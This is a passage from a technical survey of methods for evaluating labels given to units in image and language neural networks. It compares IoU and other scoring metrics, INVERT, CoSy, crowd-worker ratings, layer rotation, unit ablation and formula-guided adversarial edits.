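This decline doesn't prove that the later concepts are noise, because detection accuracy has its own bias. Suppose a unit fires on 80 of 100 images with beds and on 60 of 100 other images with pillows. *Bed OR pillow* then scores 140/200, or 0.70, compared with 0.80 for *bed* alone. Pillows clearly belong in the description, but adding them with OR lowers the score because the unit detects them less reliably than beds.

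Makinwa and colleagues saw this bias when they used detection accuracy to choose the final formula from the beam, and 438 of the 512 units got a single name. Using it only as a stopping rule worked better. The search still ranked candidates by IoU but ended once the best detection accuracy stopped improving. This left 245 units with a single name and gave the others formulas of various lengths. The researchers inspected the 245 by hand and judged that in 179 cases the name summed up what the longer formula had described.

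### Testing the metrics themselves

Neither coverage nor accuracy is a safe guide alone, as the neuron from the first section that fires only on pets shows. The six images are of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Label | Coverage | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Coverage gives *pet* the same score as *animal*, which is too broad, and accuracy gives it the same score as *dog* and *cat*, which are too narrow. Only IoU scores *pet*, the right answer, above all three. Oikarinen and colleagues, who devised the example, call coverage "recall" and accuracy "precision", but some other papers swap the two terms.

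They turned the example into two tests for any metric. In the missing-labels test, they start with the right concept for a neuron and delete its label from a random half of the images that have it, to imitate a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they add the label to random images until twice as many have it, to imitate one that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. They used neurons from image and language networks, as well as simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

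Five of the 18 metrics passed: IoU, the F1 score, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU.

Most of the other scores failed because of rare concepts. Suppose a neuron fires on exactly the 100 images, out of 200,000, that show a harp. Adding the label *harp* to 100 random images without one makes half the labels wrong, and IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. Plain accuracy, the share of images on which neuron and label agree, drops only from 1 to 0.9995, because they still agree on the other 199,900 images.

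IoU's pass supports its use in network dissection, but it is weak evidence about overfitting. The test adds extra labels to random images, whereas a formula search picks extra concepts because they overlap with the firing. A metric can therefore penalise random additions and still reward *OR harp*. Oikarinen and colleagues describe the tests as a minimum that a metric should meet.

In a second comparison, they used neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every neuron-concept pairing with each metric and measured how consistently the correct pairings ranked highest. A perfect metric would get 1, and guessing would get about 0.

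| Metric | Result | Passed both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 0.867 | yes |
| AUPRC | 0.841 | yes |
| IoU and F1 | 0.814 | yes |
| Detection accuracy | 0.804 | no |
| Activation coverage | 0.672 | no |

IoU does well here but isn't the best metric, and it is only slightly ahead of detection accuracy. Cosine similarity changes when a constant is added to all of a neuron's activations, a drawback the table doesn't show. The researchers also caution that final-layer neurons may differ from hidden ones. A neuron that gives one value per image also can't be used to test how well a metric handles pixel masks.

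### What thresholding discards

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that correlation does better because IoU first reduces every activation to firing or not firing. In this invented example, two units respond to six images:

| Unit | Dog | Dog | Wolf | Wolf | Car | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

With an activation threshold of 4, both units fire on the same four images and have an IoU of 0.5 for *dog*. Unit A's activations correlate at 0.87 with the presence of a dog, while unit B's correlate at 0. Raising the threshold to 7 would separate the units, but it would also hide that each responds to both animals. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that it is hard to find one threshold that suits every neuron.

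A formula's mask is a list of zeros and ones, so correlating it with the enlarged activation map is as easy as computing its IoU. Searching with IoU and then checking the highest-scoring formula by correlation on new images would guard against both overfitting and scores that depend on the choice of threshold.

### INVERT: formulas without pixel masks

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, drop both the threshold and the outlines. Their method, INVERT, needs only a list of what each image shows. It averages a unit's activation map into one number per image and scores a formula by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which has a simple meaning:

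```
AUC  =  P(activation on a random image that fits the formula
          >  activation on a random image that does not)
```

A score of 1 means that every image that fits the formula activates the unit more than every image that doesn't, and 0.5 is chance level. INVERT finds formulas with a beam search that takes less time than Mu and Andreas's because it combines image labels instead of masks. But like CLIP-Dissect, it ignores where in the image the unit fires.

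With AUC, the pressure on length runs the other way. In four networks trained on ImageNet, the highest score usually went to a single class. To get broader descriptions, Bykov and colleagues set a minimum share of images that a formula must cover. For one unit of a ResNet-18, raising this minimum gave

| Formula | Share of images | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck | 0.3% | 0.96 |
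| (recreational vehicle OR truck) AND NOT pickup | 0.7% | 0.92 |
| (public transport OR motor vehicle) AND NOT car | 1.6% | 0.82 |

Bykov and colleagues call this a tradeoff between simplicity and precision. Part of the tradeoff comes from the metric, because this form of AUC fails the missing-labels test. For the neuron that fires on exactly 100 harp images, deleting half the labels lowers the AUC only from 1 to 0.9999. A label that describes half of what a unit detects can therefore score almost as well as one that describes all of it.

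INVERT also includes a significance test, the Mann-Whitney U test, which estimates how likely such a difference in activations would be if the unit's activations were unrelated to the concept. In one example, a deliberately poor label had a p-value of 0.35, while INVERT's own labels all had p-values below 0.005.

This check is useful but easy to pass. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes, which is enough to make an AUC of 0.58 significant at the usual 5% level. The test also assumes that the label was chosen in advance, whereas INVERT picks the best of 1,473 concepts and their combinations. If a unit responded at random, its best single class would probably reach an AUC of about 0.64. Scores such as 0.96 are well above that, so the problem affects low-scoring labels more than high-scoring ones.

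A significant score also does not mean that the name is right. INVERT labelled one unit *African chameleon* until the researchers added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones. The label then changed to *Chinese text*, with an AUC of 0.99.

Bykov and colleagues also compared INVERT with network dissection on output neurons of known function. For three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named 73% to 87% of the neurons correctly and network dissection about 19%. This is weak evidence about network dissection's normal use, since these neurons produce one value per image and have no activation map to compare with a mask. In two segmentation networks, whose outputs do have maps, INVERT scored 98.8% to network dissection's 95.1% on one, and both scored 95.2% on the other. The gap on the first appears to be a difference of three neurons out of 81. INVERT therefore matched network dissection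 on these networks, and did so without using any masks.

### CoSy: testing a label on generated images

All these scores depend on annotated images. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, test a label on pictures made for the purpose:

1. Give the label to a text-to-image model and generate a set of pictures, for example 50.
2. Run these through the network, along with ordinary photographs as controls, and average the unit's activation map for each picture.
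3. Compare the two groups by AUC and by the difference between their mean activations, measured in standard deviations of the control group.

If a unit detects submarines, generated images of submarines should activate it more than the controls do. Kopf and colleagues checked this test on output neurons of four ImageNet classifiers. The true class names had average AUCs of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen names had 0.44 to 0.49, so the test can at least distinguish a right name from an arbitrary one.

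They then tested three labelling methods on 50 hidden neurons in each of six networks. The methods used training images to find their labels, while the control photographs came from validation data.

| Method | Range of average AUC |
|---|---|
| INVERT | 0.73 to 0.96 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.78 to 0.95 |
| MILAN | 0.44 to 0.65 |

Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that INVERT has an advantage because it chooses its labels by AUC. CLIP-Dissect had the highest mean difference in all four convolutional networks. MILAN's scores are close to chance, but this may be partly because the image generator has to draw descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing". Kopf and colleagues limited INVERT to single concepts, so the comparison doesn't show whether formulas are better than names.

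It would also be hard to settle this with CoSy. Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) argue that tests on generated images favour narrow concepts. These tests count the generated images as having the concept and the control photographs as lacking it, although some of the photographs also contain it. The labels are therefore incomplete, and the only metrics that work with such labels are those that fail the missing-labels test, including both of CoSy's.

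For the pet neuron, generated images of dogs, cats and assorted pets would all produce higher activations than nearly all of the controls. *Dog*, *cat* and *pet* would therefore each get an AUC close to 1, and only *animal* would score clearly lower. Likewise, if a unit fires on bookcases and fire stations, *bookcase* alone would get an AUC close to 1, so adding *fire station* to the formula could barely raise the score.

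Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring detection accuracy on generated images and coverage on real ones, then combining the two into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did for language models. Another option is to use a model to check every image, including the controls, for the concept.

Generated images are most useful where the probe dataset contains no relevant images. For example, an image generator can put a ball pit in a dining room, which would show whether the unit with the formula *(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room* ignores ball pits there.

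## Testing a label against people, rotated layers and the network's behaviour

IoU and the alternatives to it all compare a label with a unit's activations on a set of images. For other evidence, researchers have asked people whether the labels fit, mixed a layer's units together to see whether the mixtures still matched concepts, switched units off, and used formulas to predict when a network would make mistakes.

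### Asking people

In 2017, Bau and colleagues showed crowd workers the 15 images that activated a unit most strongly, with the active regions highlighted. They asked the workers to say yes or no to whether a phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases were network dissection labels, and others came from people who had described the same units by looking at top images. According to Zhou and colleagues, the researchers mixed the phrases at random and didn't tell the workers which were which.

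The test covered only units with a human description that workers had already accepted as valid. The network was an AlexNet trained on scenes.

| Layer | Units in the test | Human phrases accepted | Network dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

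Raters accepted the labels of 71% of the 194 rated units in conv5, which is about 138 units, or 54% of the layer. No one rated the labels of the other 62 units, so the acceptance rate for the whole layer could be lower than 71%.

The comparison also favours the human phrases, because a unit entered the test only if its human phrase had already passed once. A second group of workers still rejected 9% to 24% of these phrases, which suggests how much such judgements vary.

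Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to the vocabulary, whose colours and textures suit only a minority of the units there. Texture labels also did poorly in conv5, where workers accepted 39% of the labels for the 23 texture units, compared with 96% of the human phrases. For object units, they accepted 75% of the labels and 90% of the human phrases. The many texture labels in lists like the AlexNet one above therefore deserve less trust than the object labels.

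### Why top images cannot expose a broad label

The unit from the first section that fires only on pets shows the main weakness of such ratings. Every pet is an animal, so the unit's top images fit the label *animal* as well as *pet*. A worker might reject *animal* as vague, but the pictures would not show that it is false.

Oikarinen and colleagues point out that such ratings measure only coverage, the share of the images that make a neuron fire that also show the concept. Coverage fell for 98.7% of neurons in their missing-labels test and for none in their extra-labels test. Top images can therefore expose a label that is too narrow, such as *dog* for the pet unit, because some of those images will show cats.

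This matters especially for formulas, because adding a term with OR can't lower coverage. A worker who applied the formula literally would accept *dog OR harp* at least as often as *dog*.

Fong and Vedaldi suggest showing examples from the whole range of quality instead of only the best ones. For each concept, they rank images by how well the predicted mask fits and take one from each tenth of the ranking, leaving out images with no overlap. For dogs and airplanes, the masks of the best single unit made sense only in the higher tenths. Masks from a weighted combination of units were informative for most examples, including some of the lowest-ranked.

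### Ratings over the whole range of activations

A more thorough remedy is to ask people about images that activate the unit weakly or not at all. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used such ratings to estimate the correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of the concept. Having three people check one description against all of ImageNet's validation images would cost about $600, which is too much for a study of hundreds of units.

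The other difficulty is that crowd workers make mistakes. In a trial with clear concepts such as lizards, they gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 of them and wrongly mark about 6,500 others.

To save money, the researchers mostly sample images that should strongly affect the correlation, which are those where both the activation and SigLIP's estimate for the concept are far from average. They then weight each rating to correct for the uneven sampling. This reduced the number of ratings needed by a factor of about 30.

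To handle mistakes, they use Bayes' rule, which combines the ratings with how likely the concept was beforehand. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two workers both report it, the probability that it is really there is

```
        0.87² × 0.01
-----------------------------  =  0.31
0.87² × 0.01  +  0.13² × 0.99
```

A majority vote would treat the same two answers as certain. If SigLIP's prior estimate had been 50%, the result would be 0.98. With two workers for each of 90 images, testing one description costs $0.72, and the estimated correlation is off by about 12% to 16% on average.

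The crowd study covered the five best methods that give a single description, which left out network dissection and formulas. These were compared only automatically, using SigLIP. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, network dissection labels had an average correlation of 0.124 with the activations, and three-concept formulas had 0.140. The best single-concept method, a one-term version of Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums, had 0.241.

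The formulas' small lead is consistent with the small gain in coverage that La Rosa and colleagues measured. But this setting was unfavourable to both methods, because Broden lacks most of the animal species in ImageNet. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that methods based on Broden might do better on scene networks. How people would rate formulas over the whole range of activations is still unknown.

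### Mixing the units of a layer

A label may fit a unit well and still mislead if the unit is no more interpretable than a random mixture of units. At each position of an image, conv5 of AlexNet produces 256 values, which can be treated as coordinates in a 256-dimensional space. Each unit is one axis, and any weighted mixture of units is another direction. An earlier study had found no difference in interpretability between single units and random mixtures. If that were right, naming single units would make no more sense than naming random mixtures.

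Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the space, which replaces every unit with a mixture but loses no information. With two units and a rotation of 45 degrees, it works like this:

| Image | Unit A | Unit B | Mixture 1: 0.71 × A + 0.71 × B | Mixture 2: 0.71 × B − 0.71 × A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Car | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |

Mixture 1 responds equally to dogs and cars, so neither name fits it. Mixture 2 still responds most to cars. A later layer can recover unit A by subtracting mixture 2 from mixture 1 and multiplying by 0.71. In a random rotation of 256 units, each mixture includes all of them, with a typical weight of about 1/16. A dog unit with a value of 10 contributes about 0.6 to a mixture, and the other 255 units can easily outweigh it.

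After a random rotation, conv5 had 80% fewer unique detectors. Smaller rotations removed fewer of them. Since the next layer can undo the rotation exactly, the rotated layer is just as useful for telling scenes apart.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on Places365 and ImageNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both. To check whether a network could also learn from a rotated layer without being given the inverse rotation, they froze the lower layers and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without rotation and to 51.7% with it.

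These results are good evidence that single units are not arbitrary directions. One likely reason is that ReLU acts on each unit separately rather than on mixtures of units, though the experiment doesn't test this. Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training, which would explain why batch normalization lowers the number of unique detectors without hurting accuracy.

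The experiment also showed that top images can be misleading. One random mixture seemed to detect heads, and its top images looked highly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single unit's. The earlier study judged mixtures by their top images, which probably explains why it found no difference.

But single units may not be the best directions, because random mixtures are a weak baseline. Fong and Vedaldi's learned combinations are also directions in this space, and they outlined about three quarters of concepts in conv5 at least as well as the best single unit did. They also matched or beat the best single unit for 88% of concepts at deciding whether an image contains the concept. Units therefore seem much better than random mixtures but usually worse than mixtures fitted to a particular concept.

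A harder test would be to search for the rotation that gives the most unique detectors on one set of images, then compare it with the original units on another set. If the original units still gave more unique detectors, we would have much better reason to call them the natural parts of the layer.

### Are selective units important?

Neither ratings nor rotations show whether a network relies on a unit. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this by forcing units to zero one at a time. They wanted to know whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones a network can least afford to lose. For each unit, they took the class with the highest average activation and calculated

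```
                       mean on that class  −  mean on all other classes
class selectivity  =  --------------------------------------------------
                       mean on that class  +  mean on all other classes
```

A unit that averages 6 on bedrooms and 2 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds to only one class has a selectivity of 1.

Selective units were no more important than others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so removing a more selective unit tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed no relationship. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet gave a similar overall result. The researchers concluded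 that highly selective units may even harm a network, and that methods for understanding networks through such units may be misleading.

This seriously challenges the idea that readable units matter most, but it doesn't apply directly to network dissection. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for output classes, and they say it is unclear whether the result extends to features. A unit that fires on every wheel and nothing else would be a perfect wheel detector, but it could have low class selectivity because buses, bicycles and tractors all have wheels.

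### One class at a time

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy does not show most of the damage. They removed a bed unit from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. A loss of 23 percentage points on one class lowers the average over 365 equally common classes by 0.06 points. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50%.

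More than half of the units in conv5 caused accuracy on at least one class to drop by over 10%, while overall accuracy never fell by as much as 1%. Units with higher class selectivity tended to cause a larger drop on their worst-affected class. Units with a high IoU with a concept also tended to cause larger drops, but this relationship was weaker. The researchers take this to mean that units that closely match a concept contribute to many classes.

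Picking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, since some class will always do worse by chance. The most important part of the reply is therefore a control that uses the rotation described above. Zhou and colleagues removed random mixtures of units and found smaller drops in accuracy on the worst-affected class. Removing a random series of units also barely changed accuracy on a given class, whereas removing the ten units that mattered most to that class lowered it by more than 40%.

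A simple classifier, trained on three AlexNets and tested on two others, predicted which class the loss of a unit would harm most. Using the unit's IoU with each of roughly 1,200 concepts, it picked the right class for 38.7% of units, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. So concept scores carry information about what a unit is for. But the classifier used the whole list of scores, so the result doesn't show how well the top-scoring concept alone would predict the damage.

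The two studies' findings agree more than their conclusions suggest. A selective unit can have almost no effect on the average score and still be very important for recognising bedrooms. Accuracy on bedrooms is the relevant measure for someone who wants to understand how the network recognises them.

### Removing groups of units

In the 2020 ski-resort experiment described in the first section, Bau and colleagues also switched off larger groups of units and tested other kinds of scene. They did not retrain the network afterwards. They ranked the layer's 512 units by importance on training images, then tested groups of them on new images so that units that seemed important only by chance would not inflate the result.

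| Units switched off | Ski resorts against other scenes | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | not reported |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| All except those 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

Without these 20 units, the network can hardly recognise ski resorts but does almost as well overall. If the other units are removed instead, it recognises ski resorts nearly as well as the full network but fails at most other scenes. The pattern holds for other classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

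This is strong evidence that the network relies on small groups of units for particular scenes. It is less direct evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them caused and read the labels afterwards. The top four units' labels for ski resorts, which are snow, mountains, houses and trees, suit the scene, but one can often find a connection between a scene and four common things. Researchers could test this by asking people to match lists of labels to scenes without telling them which belong together.

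An experiment on image generators is a better test of the labels, because the researchers chose the units by label first. In a network that generates pictures of churches, they switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for *tree*. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Other objects remained, and the network filled in parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. The label predicted what would change. Nearly half of the tree area remained, presumably because other units also help to produce trees.

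They also set 20 *door* units to a high value at chosen positions. Doors appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in the sky or on a tree. So the units' effect can depend on the surroundings, which you can't tell from the label *door*.

### What removal can miss

Several units may do the same job. If two units both detect snow and either one is enough, removing only one changes nothing, even though removing both does a lot of damage. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) warns that such redundancy can make single-unit experiments misleading. A small effect from removing one unit is therefore weak evidence that the unit is unimportant.

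A large effect from removing a unit can also mislead. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) notes that the network being tested was trained with the unit present. A network trained without a bed unit might have learned to recognise bedrooms from other cues. The experiment shows that this trained network needs the unit, but it doesn't show that the task requires one like it.

The replacement value also matters. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. The average may be a value the unit rarely takes, whereas zero is common after a ReLU. Researchers should probably try both and report whether the ranking of units stays the same.

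### Using formulas to predict mistakes

If a formula describes a unit correctly, it should suggest how to fool the network. Mu and Andreas tested this with "copy-paste" adversarial examples, which are crude, visible edits to a picture. They studied the last layer before classification, where the weight between a unit and a class shows how strongly the unit counts for or against that class. They looked for classes with a strongly weighted unit whose formula contained an odd concept, then edited a picture to activate or silence the unit.

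One unit that helps the network recognise a *swimming hole* has the formula *(water OR river) AND NOT blue*. When the researchers made the water in a picture blue, the network changed its answer from swimming hole to grotto. A unit with a strong weight for *clean room* also responds to ice and igloos. When the researchers pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network classified the picture as a clean room.

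Mu and Andreas then gave the edited pictures to an AlexNet, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-161 trained on the same scenes. The blue-water edit worked on many of the networks, but the igloo edit did not transfer in the same way. They conclude that the blue-water edit exploits a bias in the training photographs, while the igloo edit exploits a peculiarity of the network they had studied.

An edit that also fools other networks is more useful for finding flaws in the data but less informative about the unit, because if networks without that unit make the same mistake, the unit may not be needed to explain it. The igloo fits the unit's formula better in this respect, because the mistake seems to be as specific to the network as the unit is. One could test the connection directly by pasting in the igloo while holding the unit at its original value. If the network then answered "corridor" again, the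 unit would be responsible for the mistake.

Mu and Andreas also varied the size and position of the pasted objects. The igloo edit was quite reliable as long as the igloo was not too small, but an edit that turned a street into a fire escape was less reliable. They made all the edits by hand, so the examples show that formulas can lead to successful edits but not how often. A fairer trial would fix the edits in advance, count the failures, and compare the results with those from pasting in random objects of the same size.

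### A network that reads sentence pairs

The same approach exposed more obvious shortcuts in a language network that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Mu and Andreas ran 10,000 sentence pairs through the network. Their concepts were the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, recorded separately for each sentence, and four levels of word overlap between the two sentences. Each pair counted once, as a pixel does in an image, and a unit counted as firing if its activation was above zero.

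The first term in the formula for unit 39 is the presence of "nobody" in the second sentence, and the formula has an IoU of 0.465. The unit counts strongly against "follows" and somewhat in favour of "contradicts". In one example, the first sentence says that three women are preparing a meal in a kitchen, and the second says that the ladies are cooking. The network correctly predicted "follows". The researchers then changed the second sentence to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", which may or may not be true given the first, so the correct label became "neutral", but the network predicted "contradicts".

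"Nobody" is one of the two words most closely associated with contradictions in this kind of data, so the network had learned a shortcut that usually works. Other units respond to words such as "sitting" or "couch" in the second sentence, or to a man who appears in the first sentence but not the second. Adding "near a couch" to a sentence about women sitting around a table also made the network wrongly predict a contradiction.

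### When readable units go with mistakes

Mu and Andreas also tested whether the network is more accurate when units with better explanations fire. For each unit, they measured the whole network's accuracy on the inputs where the unit fires, then correlated that accuracy with the unit's IoU.

| Network | Maximum formula length | Correlation between IoU and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 10 | +0.31 |
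| Sentence pairs | 3 | −0.60 |

"Compositional Explanations of Neurons" attributes the opposite signs for images and text to the concepts available. Image annotations name things relevant to recognising scenes, so a unit that matches them well probably detects something useful. But single words can seldom determine whether one sentence follows from another, so a unit that is described well by a short rule about words probably relies on a shortcut.

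The effect of formula length supports this explanation. In the scene network, the correlation became stronger as formulas grew longer. In the language network, the negative correlation was clearest with short formulas, which can express only crude rules.

The correlations are moderate, however, and account for about 10% and 36% of the variation in accuracy. They also don't show that a unit makes the network more or less accurate. A unit that fires on pool tables, for example, could have both a high IoU and a high accuracy because pool tables are easy to outline and poolrooms are easy to recognise with or without the unit. Comparing the network's accuracy on the same images with and without the unit would test whether the unit itself affects accuracy.

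Mu and Andreas warn against relying too heavily on their explanations as causal proof, especially in high-stakes work such as searching for biases. They write that explanations of single neurons cannot "establish definitive causal chains between inputs and decisions".

### Which test supports which claim

A label can be read as a claim about best match, exclusivity or reliance. Ratings of top images mainly give evidence about best match, while ratings of images from the whole activation range also give evidence about exclusivity. Only changing the units tests reliance directly.

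| Result | Claim it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People accept a label for the top images | The concept is present where the unit fires most strongly | Whether the label is too broad |
| Ratings over the whole range correlate with activation | The label helps to predict when the unit fires and when it doesn't | Whether the network uses the unit |
| Random mixtures match fewer concepts than units | Single units are a reasonable thing to name | Whether any particular label is right, or other directions are better |
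| Removing a unit harms one class | The finished network relies on the unit for that class | Whether the named concept is the reason |
| Changing units chosen by label changes the named object in generated pictures | These units help to produce that object | Which other units also do so |
| An edit based on a formula changes the network's answer | The formula helped to find a weakness | Whether this unit caused the mistake |
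| IoU correlates with accuracy across units | Well-explained units fire on inputs that the network finds easier or harder | Whether the units themselves affect accuracy |

A researcher would have to combine several of these tests to claim that a network recognises ski resorts partly by detecting snow. The unit's activation should follow the presence of snow across all kinds of images, and removing the unit should make the network worse at recognising ski resorts. Erasing the snow from pictures of ski resorts should also make the network less likely to recognise them, and most of that effect should disappear when the researcher holds the unit at its value from the unedited picture.
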